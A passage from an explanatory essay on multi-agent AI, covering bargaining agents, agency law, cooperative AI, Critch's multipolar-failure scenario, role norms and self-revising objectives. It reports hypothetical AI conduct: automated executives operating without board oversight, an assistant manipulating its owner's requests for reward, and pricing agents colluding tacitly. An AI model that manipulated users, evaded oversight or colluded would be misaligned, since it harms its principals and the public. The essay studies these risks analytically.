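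The agents did better at arranging meetings, though on average they still settled for times below the midpoint of what was available to the user. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026) trains small models to bargain, using both of Microsoft's tasks and four others.

### A week of trading with real belongings

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a trial with real goods that the company ran in December 2025. Claude interviewed 69 employees in the San Francisco office about what they wanted to buy and sell, and each received a budget of $100. Their agents then posted listings and haggled in the company's messaging system without consulting the employees. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total. The employees then handed over the goods, and one ended up with the same snowboard he already owned.

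Anthropic also ran three parallel markets whose deals did not count. In two of them, it randomly gave each person either Claude Opus 4.5, then its strongest model, or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. People with Opus completed about two more deals each than people with Haiku. For the same item, an Opus agent got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. The median price was $12. The same owner sold a broken folding bicycle to the same buyer for $65 through Opus and $38 through Haiku.

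The people with the weaker agent, Haiku, did not seem to notice. On a scale where 4 means fair to both sides, they rated their deals 4.06 on average, and people with Opus rated theirs 4.05. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one of these markets and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred their Haiku results. If people had ranked the two at random, a split at least that uneven would occur about a third of the time.

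Asking an agent to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect on prices once Anthropic accounted for aggressive sellers' higher asking prices. The trial shows that agents can trade ordinary belongings for people and leave them content with the results. But the participants were volunteers trading with colleagues, and Anthropic says it did not make the market especially competitive or adversarial. A business that sells to the same model every day would have far more reason than these volunteers to study how it negotiates.

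### Duties to the principal, and answering to third parties

An agent that closes a deal at the worst price its user would accept has completed its task but served the user badly. The law has long dealt with this problem in human agents. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) explains that a legal agent agrees to act on a principal's behalf and under the principal's control. The agent must put the principal's interests first, take the care normally expected of such agents and stay within its authority. In return, the principal must cover the costs the agent incurs by acting within that authority.

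The law does not require complete instructions. In one example, someone tells an assistant that an urgent document must reach an office 250 miles away by nine the next morning. The assistant chooses a $150 courier, although others charge $100 and $75. The assistant probably had the authority to do this, because a reasonable person could have understood the request as allowing it. This standard suits software agents, since a user who asks for dinner with live music won't specify what to do in every case. An agent that maximises a utility function would need a price for each hour of delay before it could choose the courier.

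Desai and Riedl argue that computer science's theory of agents covers the user but leaves out third parties, who are central to agency law. They make a similar criticism of Kolt's *Governing AI Agents*, which also applies agency law to software but, they say, concentrates on harm to principals. A Canadian case shows why third parties matter. In 2022 an Air Canada chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could get a discount. The airline argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot told him, and suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. The tribunal rejected this defence, which would have left the customer with a claim only against a program that had no money.

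Desai and Riedl want designers to use the legal duties as a list of requirements, but only by analogy. A human agent who cheats may lose the job or face a lawsuit, and neither threat works on software in the same way. The safeguard for software is that other programs accept only certain requests from it. In Bansal and colleagues' market, a restaurant's agent can propose an order but cannot take a payment by itself. A limit like this is more reliable than a threat, but it cannot stop an agent from making a bad purchase within the rules.

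Identifying the principal is also harder. *AI Agents are not ready* argues that trainers, hosts, application developers and users jointly shape an agent's behaviour, while agency law assumes one principal and one agent. A developer might, for example, earn commission from the sellers its shopping agent recommends. The law lets a principal dismiss a bad agent, but the people Haiku represented did not know they were getting worse prices. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026), which tests the duties of negotiating agents, likewise found that reaching an agreement does not prove an agent represented its user faithfully.

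*A Legal Framework for AI Agents*, from the newsletter Hyperdimensional, proposes applying agency law more directly and updating it as problems arise, because nobody can foresee them all. One advantage is that courts already know these rules. But loyal agents can still produce a bad market. The sellers' agents that charged $30 in the earlier example were serving their principals well, and in delegation games two perfectly aligned agents can still leave both principals worse off than necessary.

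### Talk, names and rules of priority

Desai and Riedl contrast the new agents with self-driving cars, which they describe as serving an individual user and not negotiating with other machines. Neither description fits a robotaxi well, since it acts for a company as well as a passenger and has to settle with other vehicles who goes first. But a robotaxi does have far fewer ways to communicate than a shopping agent, which can ask about a price, explain what its user needs and propose a compromise. Words are also easier to fake than a car's movements, because a restaurant can claim an award it never won, while a car that pulls out has partly committed itself.

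New identities are also easier to create for software agents than for vehicles. People can recognise a Waymo, and the police know where to send its citations. An agent can join Bansal and colleagues' market by supplying only a name and a description. If a real market were as open, a dishonest business could return under a new name. It could also register seven agents against three honest rivals and, if all ten were equally fast, answer first 70% of the time. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) lists one technical standard, ERC-8004, for checking an agent's identity and past behaviour, and others for access and payment. It marks the question of which agent gets something that many want as "Not yet answered".

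Traffic has at least partial answers to that question, such as the convention that the car on the right goes first. Online markets could borrow answers from older markets, such as the batch auction, in which the operator collects offers for a set period and considers them together, so replying a second sooner brings no advantage. The owner of an online marketplace can impose such a rule on everyone at once, which no car company can do on a public road.

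## Proposals for a different general model of an agent

A batch auction changes how agents interact but not how they are designed. Since 2020, several research groups have argued that the textbook description of an agent is a poor starting point. They disagree about what it leaves out. Some point to the ability to cooperate, others to pressures that act on every agent at once, the duties that come with a role, or the possibility that an agent's aims should change.

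### Cooperation as the basic problem

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) proposed a research programme on how people and machines can improve their joint welfare. In a 2021 *Nature* commentary, excerpted in The Living Library's *Cooperative AI*, Dafoe and several co-authors wrote that AI research has "long been steeped in a kind of methodological individualism", and cited introductory textbooks as evidence. This is a little unfair to Russell and Norvig, who classify taxi driving as a multi-agent task, although they build their basic definitions around one agent.

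Dafoe and colleagues name four abilities a machine needs to cooperate, and illustrate each with self-driving cars. One, understanding, includes judging whether a pedestrian who is walking fast and looking at a phone has noticed the car. Another, communication, includes reading a police officer's wave or warning the cars behind about debris on the road.

Commitment is the ability to make a promise that others can rely on. One example is a driver who is waiting for a parking space and blocking the cars behind her. She would let them pass if she could be sure that none of them would take the space. Suppose, with invented numbers, that she is delaying three cars by 60 seconds each. Letting them pass takes 5 seconds of her time, but she would lose 300 seconds if one of them took the space. If she values a second of their time at a tenth of her own, letting them pass is worth 18 − 5 = 13 seconds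 of her time, so she does it only if the chance of losing the space is below 13/300, or about 4%. Strangers cannot give her a promise she can rely on, but a robotaxi company could by announcing that its cars never take a space someone else is waiting for, as long as drivers recognise the cars and the company keeps its word.

Institutions are the rules and organisations that give people a reason to cooperate. Dafoe and colleagues ask whether a navigation app could give directions that benefit everyone and that each driver has reason to follow. Suppose a wide road always takes 30 minutes and a short road takes $10+20f$ minutes, where $f$ is the share of drivers who use it. Drivers choosing for themselves all take the short road, which then also takes 30 minutes. If only half took it, their trip would take 20 minutes and the average for all drivers would fall to 25. But each driver whom the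 app sends to the wide road could save 10 minutes by ignoring it. A toll on the short road equivalent to 10 minutes removes that incentive, and if the city shares the proceeds equally, every driver is better off by the equivalent of 5 minutes.

An engineer who followed this programme would train and test machines on tasks where success depends on these abilities and can be measured. Dafoe and colleagues expect much of the research to deal with parties whose aims coincide. They want more work on mixed motives, where one party may deceive another or break a promise. They also ask in *Nature* for more research on norms and on social tools that promote cooperation, according to the University of Waterloo's *Kate Larson and her colleagues publish commentary*.

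Some experimental results support the emphasis on understanding. *Multi-Agent Systems*, an essay on groups that mix people and machines, describes negotiating programs that took account of people's altruism and selfishness. When negotiating with people, these programs did better than programs that played game-theoretic equilibrium strategies. According to the essay, early research found that designers had to build in the capacity to collaborate from the start because they could not add it later.

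Cooperative AI does not replace the textbook agent, though. A machine could use all four abilities to maximise one fixed utility function. It could also use them against people, since a machine that can make credible promises can also make credible threats. Dafoe and colleagues warn that cooperation can exclude outsiders, and that some of its skills are close to those of coercion.

### Harm from a process among many agents

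In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Andrew Critch (2021) argues that AI could do catastrophic harm without any single person or machine being the cause. He focuses on processes that continue when one participant is disrupted and in which it matters little who performs each step. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and that person catches up. Whoever is in front chooses the way. Stopping one person from going can be harder than persuading the whole group to eat elsewhere.

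Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who contributed to the idea, commented, as tkgilbert, that such events are easier to understand from the structure of a market than from the conduct of particular firms. That structure includes, for instance, whether there are monopolies or unions and who regulates the firms.

In Critch's main story, companies adopt software that automates management. Companies that don't adopt it fall behind, so it spreads to nearly every industry, and the automated companies increasingly trade with one another. They sell people cheap goods, which makes it hard to prove in court that they do harm. Eventually they use up resources that people need and machines do not, such as farmland and drinking water, and humanity dies out. Critch retells the story with engineers losing their jobs before managers, and again with banks that automate instead of being bypassed. The ending stays the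 same because companies that produce faster still outcompete the rest.

A solution focused on the agents would give each of them a strong preference against harming people, while one focused on the process would reduce the competitive pressure and change the rules under which the companies deal with one another. Critch considers both arguably necessary. For an engineer, this means asking both whether a product serves its buyer and what happens when every company in an industry uses it.

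The stories describe how such a process could unfold, but they give no reason to think it likely. The repeated ending also doesn't show that the process is robust, since Critch wrote all the versions. Delegation games, in which loyal agents can still produce bad results for everyone, are better evidence for his general point.

### Whether loyal agents would prevent it

In the discussion of the post, several readers objected that the machines in these stories do not serve their owners. One asked why an automated chief executive that was aligned with its shareholders, meaning that it did what they wanted, would not explain to the board where events were heading. Another argued that people could ask aligned machines to design cooperative ones, and that machines that did not yet cooperate would have a reason to change if they saw even a small chance that their rivals would do the same. A further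 reply was that a few governments are powerful enough to force a slowdown, and that aligned advisers would warn them in time.

Critch answered that alignment is a matter of degree and that competition reduces it. In his scenario, the automated executive consults the board at first, but the meetings slow the company down, so the board tells it to act without them. The executive may warn that its decisions will then match the board's wishes less closely. The board accepts this because rival boards are doing the same, though each board wishes the others would stop.

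A small game shows where the two sides differ. The numbers are invented monthly profits for a company and its rival, minus the harm each suffers from unsupervised decisions.

| | Rival keeps its meetings | Rival drops them |
|---|---|---|
| Company keeps its meetings | 5, 5 | 2, 7 |
| Company drops them | 7, 2 | 3, 3 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, so an aligned executive advising on a single month would recommend dropping the meetings. It would also see that both companies would gain from an agreement to keep them. Suppose that each threatens to drop its meetings for good if it catches the other cheating, that catching a cheat takes $n$ months, and that each month counts for 10% less than the one before. Cheating does not pay if

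$$7(1-0.9^n)+3(0.9^n)\le 5,\quad\text{that is, } 0.9^n\ge 0.5$$

The agreement therefore holds only if cheating is detected within six months. Aligned executives could draw up the agreement and monitor for violations, which supports the critics. But they also need a way to inspect each other's companies, which depends on commitment and institutions. Critch mentions antitrust law as a further obstacle, because it restricts what competitors may agree to.

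The critics also doubted that competition would be strong enough to drive people out. One of them considered an owner who saves 95% of her income in an economy where the average savings rate is 99%, and estimated that her share of the economy would fall by about half by the time it had grown 10,000 times larger. If wealth grows at a rate proportional to the savings rate, she loses less, keeping about 69% of her original share ($10{,}000^{95/99-1}\approx0.69$). Critch accepted that supporting people costs little in the long run, but thought that companies that ignored human values would gain a larger advantage early on.

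The dispute is partly about words. The critics consider a machine misaligned in the ordinary sense if it keeps its owner content with each decision while drifting away from what the owner wants. Critch would have called it imperfectly aligned, but was willing to use their term. The practical disagreement is over which research to do first. Critch expects technology companies to work on alignment anyway, since they want products that do as they are told, so he thinks an additional researcher would achieve more by studying how companies and countries can bargain.

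### Norms for a social role

An agreement between companies still has to specify how their machines should behave. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that each system should be held to norms that suit its social role and are negotiated by the people it affects, rather than to one user's preferences or the combined preferences of humanity. Under this standard, a self-driving car should follow the rules of the road, and a general assistant should behave as a good assistant would. Drivership applies a similar idea to one role.

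The main technical argument for combining preferences is a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955. Suppose that every person and the machine satisfy the consistency conditions of expected utility theory, and that everyone agrees on the probabilities. Suppose also that the machine prefers outcome $x$ to outcome $y$ whenever every person does. Its utility function must then be a weighted sum of theirs:

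$$U(x)=w_1U_1(x)+w_2U_2(x)+\dots+w_nU_n(x)$$

The theorem does not determine the weights. In the restaurant taxi example, multiplying the passenger's score by 2.5 was enough to make the taxi block the cycle lane. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also doubt that one scale can represent everything a person values, let alone everything that different people value. They think no company would have an incentive to build a machine that served all of humanity impartially.

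Following a norm requires less information than adding up everyone's preferences. The taxi can obey a rule against blocking cycle lanes without knowing how strongly each cyclist objects. A norm can also protect a minority. In one of Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' examples, most users say they would enjoy a chatbot that reproduces copyrighted stories. Adding up their answers favours copying, but a fair agreement might give the copyright holders a veto.

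Under this proposal, engineers ask people which of two actions better meets the standard for the role, rather than which they would like better. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that companies already do something like this when they train chatbots on human ratings, because the raters judge whether an answer is helpful, harmless and truthful. If the people affected have not reached an agreement, the designer could use the norms they would agree to, as in virtual bargaining.

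Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also describe a problem that can arise when an assistant has one utility function for all its tasks. Suppose an assistant can earn 9 points for reordering groceries and only 5 for comparing pensions, which is harder. If it maximises its total over a month, it gains 4 points each time it persuades its owner to ask for groceries instead of a pension comparison. They propose that the assistant rank outcomes within a given series of tasks but not across different series, so that it has no reason to influence what the owner asks for. They acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to build this at scale.

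The disagreement with the textbook is smallest for self-driving cars, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues class among tools of limited scope. They think a utility function can be adequate for a narrow task, such as planning a trip, where people are willing to trade one value against another. Their objection applies mainly to general assistants, which work in many areas of someone's life.

Negotiated norms also have weaknesses. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that many existing social norms are oppressive. A manufacturer can also pay people to attend every meeting about the rules for its cars, while most cyclists will not know about the meetings. People may agree more easily on a general standard than on weights, but a general standard can leave hard cases open, as with the Highway Code's instruction to move back promptly after overtaking without cutting in.

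### Agents that revise their objectives

Rules that people negotiate in advance may not suit machines that keep learning after release. *Emergent Machina Sapiens Urge Rethinking Multi-Agent Paradigms in Critical Infrastructures* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proposes that agents adjust their own objectives as they interact with others. It argues that game theory and multi-agent learning usually assume fixed objectives and a designer who plans the coordination, whereas the cars on a road will come from companies that have not planned together.

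In one hypothetical example, a cautious car classifies another car's driving as aggressive and stops abruptly at a roundabout. A third car had predicted that it would keep moving, and a chain of collisions follows. In another example, an electric car's battery system limits charging to make the battery last, while the wall charger tries to deliver as much power as possible before the price rises.

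In Li and colleagues' framework, an agent has a goal, a policy, a learning method, accumulated experience and relationships with other agents. Protocols, which are rules that the agents learn together, modify the goal. The simplest protocol is a penalty:

$$J_i^{\mathcal P}=J_i-\alpha H_i$$

Here $J_i$ is the original goal of agent $i$, $H_i$ measures some unwanted behaviour and $\alpha$ is the strength of the penalty. In the earlier merging example, the car saved 2 seconds and delayed the other driver by 3. If $H_i$ is the delay, the merge is worth $2-3\alpha$, and the car decides not to merge once $\alpha$ exceeds 2/3. A car with a prosocial orientation made the same choice by ordinary maximisation, so Li and colleagues' addition is an $\alpha$ that changes with experience.

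It is less clear what should guide the change. Li and colleagues represent it as

$$\frac{d\mathcal P}{dt}=-\gamma(\mathcal P-\mathcal P^*)$$

where $\mathcal P$ is the present protocol, $\mathcal P^*$ is the one that the agents settle on and $\gamma$ is the speed of adjustment. This equation makes the agents approach $\mathcal P^*$ by assumption. It does not explain how they find it or why it would be good. In one special case, $\mathcal P^*$ maximises the sum of all the agents' goals, which brings back Harsanyi's formula with equal weights. Li and colleagues add that protocols may never settle down.

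Li and colleagues recognise a deeper difficulty, which they call the dilemma of self-reference. An agent that revises its goal needs a standard for telling improvements from mistakes. If that standard is fixed, a defender of the textbook model can call it the agent's real utility function. If the agent can revise the standard too, it could change its goal for the worse. They suggest basing revisions on a stable framework, but leave its contents to future research.

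In their driving example, the cars also learn by experiment. One car tests how closely it can follow another and learns the limit from a minor collision. On a public road, that collision would also harm the people in the car ahead. Waymo's policy already changes in response to complaints and citations, but its engineers and regulators can examine an update before the cars use it. Agents that revised their own goals would need a similar check. They might also learn to cooperate against the public. Li and colleagues warn that energy systems that learn to set prices could collude without exchanging messages.

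### The defence of utility maximisation

Defenders of the textbook agent can accept that cooperation, norms and learning matter and still see no need for a new model. They can treat other people, and what those people believe about the agent, as part of the environment, and add other people's welfare to the utility function. They can also point out that any consistent behaviour maximises something, so a better agent would still be maximising utility.

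The framework also has practical advantages. Naudé quotes the computer scientist Marcus Hutter's view that every task requiring intelligence can be written as maximising some expected utility. Experiments in which people violate the theory matter less for machines, because engineers can design a machine to comply with it. Naudé also cites a study in which recommendation programs predicted customers' choices better when their designers used utility functions from economics, which account for how one product can replace or complement another.

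According to *Multi-Agent Systems*, researchers have extended the single-agent model to represent what other people in the environment believe and how they decide, often within Markov decision processes. The model can therefore account for other people to a large extent, but it has difficulty when they are also modelling the agent.

Suppose a self-driving car and a human driver meet at a junction, and each rounds every probability to the nearest tenth. The driver's belief about whether the car will yield can then take one of 11 values, from 0 to 1. The car does not know which value she holds, so it needs to assign a probability to each. The driver may also wonder what the car believes about her.

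| Belief | Possible versions |
|---|---|
| Driver's, about whether the car will yield | 11 |
| Car's, about the driver's belief | 184,756 |
| Driver's, about the car's belief about her belief | About $10^{46}$ |

Each row leads to another without end. Mathematicians can define an object that contains all the levels, so the regress is not a contradiction, but no car can search through it. Two cars with equally powerful computers cannot simulate each other completely either, because each simulation would have to contain itself.

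The defender of the single-agent model can stop the regress after a few levels of reasoning, as level-k models do, but the right action may depend on where the other party stops. Looking for an equilibrium avoids this problem but means adopting the central tool of the multi-party model. The regress does little harm where a convention has already settled what everyone expects.

**Other people's welfare in the utility function.** Concern for others can also be circular, but this circle is easy to resolve. Suppose two drivers each care about how well off the other is, including the other's concern for them. If $r_1$ and $r_2$ are their own rewards and $a$, between 0 and 1, is the strength of their concern, then $u_1=r_1+au_2$ and $u_2=r_2+au_1$. Substituting one into the other gives

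$$u_1=\frac{r_1+a\,r_2}{1-a^2}$$

so each simply gives the other's reward a weight of $a$. The mathematics of this step is sound.

A welfare term doesn't settle which preferences deserve weight. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that people adapt their preferences to what is available. Cyclists who have never had a safe lane may have stopped asking for one, and a car that learned their preferences would take this as a sign that they don't mind. A welfare term also allows any interest to be traded against others. If enough passengers were in a hurry, their combined interests would outweigh those of a pedestrian on a crossing, unless the designer gave hers a very large weight because she has right of way. The utility function would then only record a priority that comes from the right-of-way norm.

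**Any behaviour can be described as utility maximisation.** For any policy $\pi$, we can define a utility function that equals 1 if the agent always does what $\pi$ prescribes and 0 otherwise. An agent that follows $\pi$ maximises this function. As Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note, even an agent that does nothing counts as a utility maximiser. So does the driverless car that stopped for a waving family and then set off just as they did. Because the description fits good and bad drivers equally well, it cannot help an engineer build a good one.

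Defenders might reply that an agent without a utility function would be open to exploitation, because someone could lead it through a series of trades, each of which it accepts, until it is worse off than when it began. In the rulebook example, path C was better than path D, and path B was not ranked against either. A planner that treated unranked paths as interchangeable might switch from C to B and then from B to D, which is worse than C. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that the agent never accept an option worse than one it has already turned down. The planner then refuses the switch to D and loses nothing, though it still has no complete ranking. A defender could describe this planner too as maximising a utility function over its whole history of choices, but that description is empty because it fits every policy.

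Utility maximisation becomes informative when a designer limits what the utility function may depend on, for example to travel time, injuries and comfort. It then rules out some behaviour, and an engineer can check whether the result is acceptable. Naudé concludes that expected utility theory restricts AI to narrow applications, which he calls "small worlds". A lane on a quiet motorway may be a small world, but a junction where everyone is trying to guess one another's actions probably isn't. Both utility maximisation and multi-party models face computational limits. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that many utility functions are too hard to maximise exactly, but they also acknowledge that finding an equilibrium is intractable for most games.

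### From argument to trial

These proposals are supported mainly by argument. Dafoe and colleagues set out an agenda, Critch tells stories, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues make a philosophical case, and Li and colleagues describe hypothetical traffic and power grids without simulating them. Tests of working software provide evidence about parts of the proposals. In Microsoft's 2026 bargaining tests, for instance, agents that communicated fluently still accepted nearly the worst price their users would pay. This supports Dafoe and colleagues' view that researchers should study communication between parties with conflicting interests.

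Governments have begun to consider interactions between agents as a distinct source of risk. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Risks and controls for multi agent systems* (2026) separates failures in how agents interact from failures in how organisations govern them. The settings it considers include one where a system's operator tightly restricts what the agents may do and another where general-purpose agents take part in "polycentric governance", in which several bodies share authority.

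A trial of role-based norms could use two versions of the same car in a simulator, one maximising a weighted sum of everyone's preferences and the other following rules negotiated by passengers, cyclists and residents. People from each group could then judge recordings of both without knowing which was which. Testing Critch's argument would take several competing companies, some able to inspect their rivals' systems and some not, to see whether supervision lasts longer where inspection is possible. Such trials could begin in a laboratory. *Multi-Agent Systems* describes Colored Trails, a family of games for studying how people and programs negotiate, and explains that researchers use such test systems because trials in real settings can pose practical and ethical problems.
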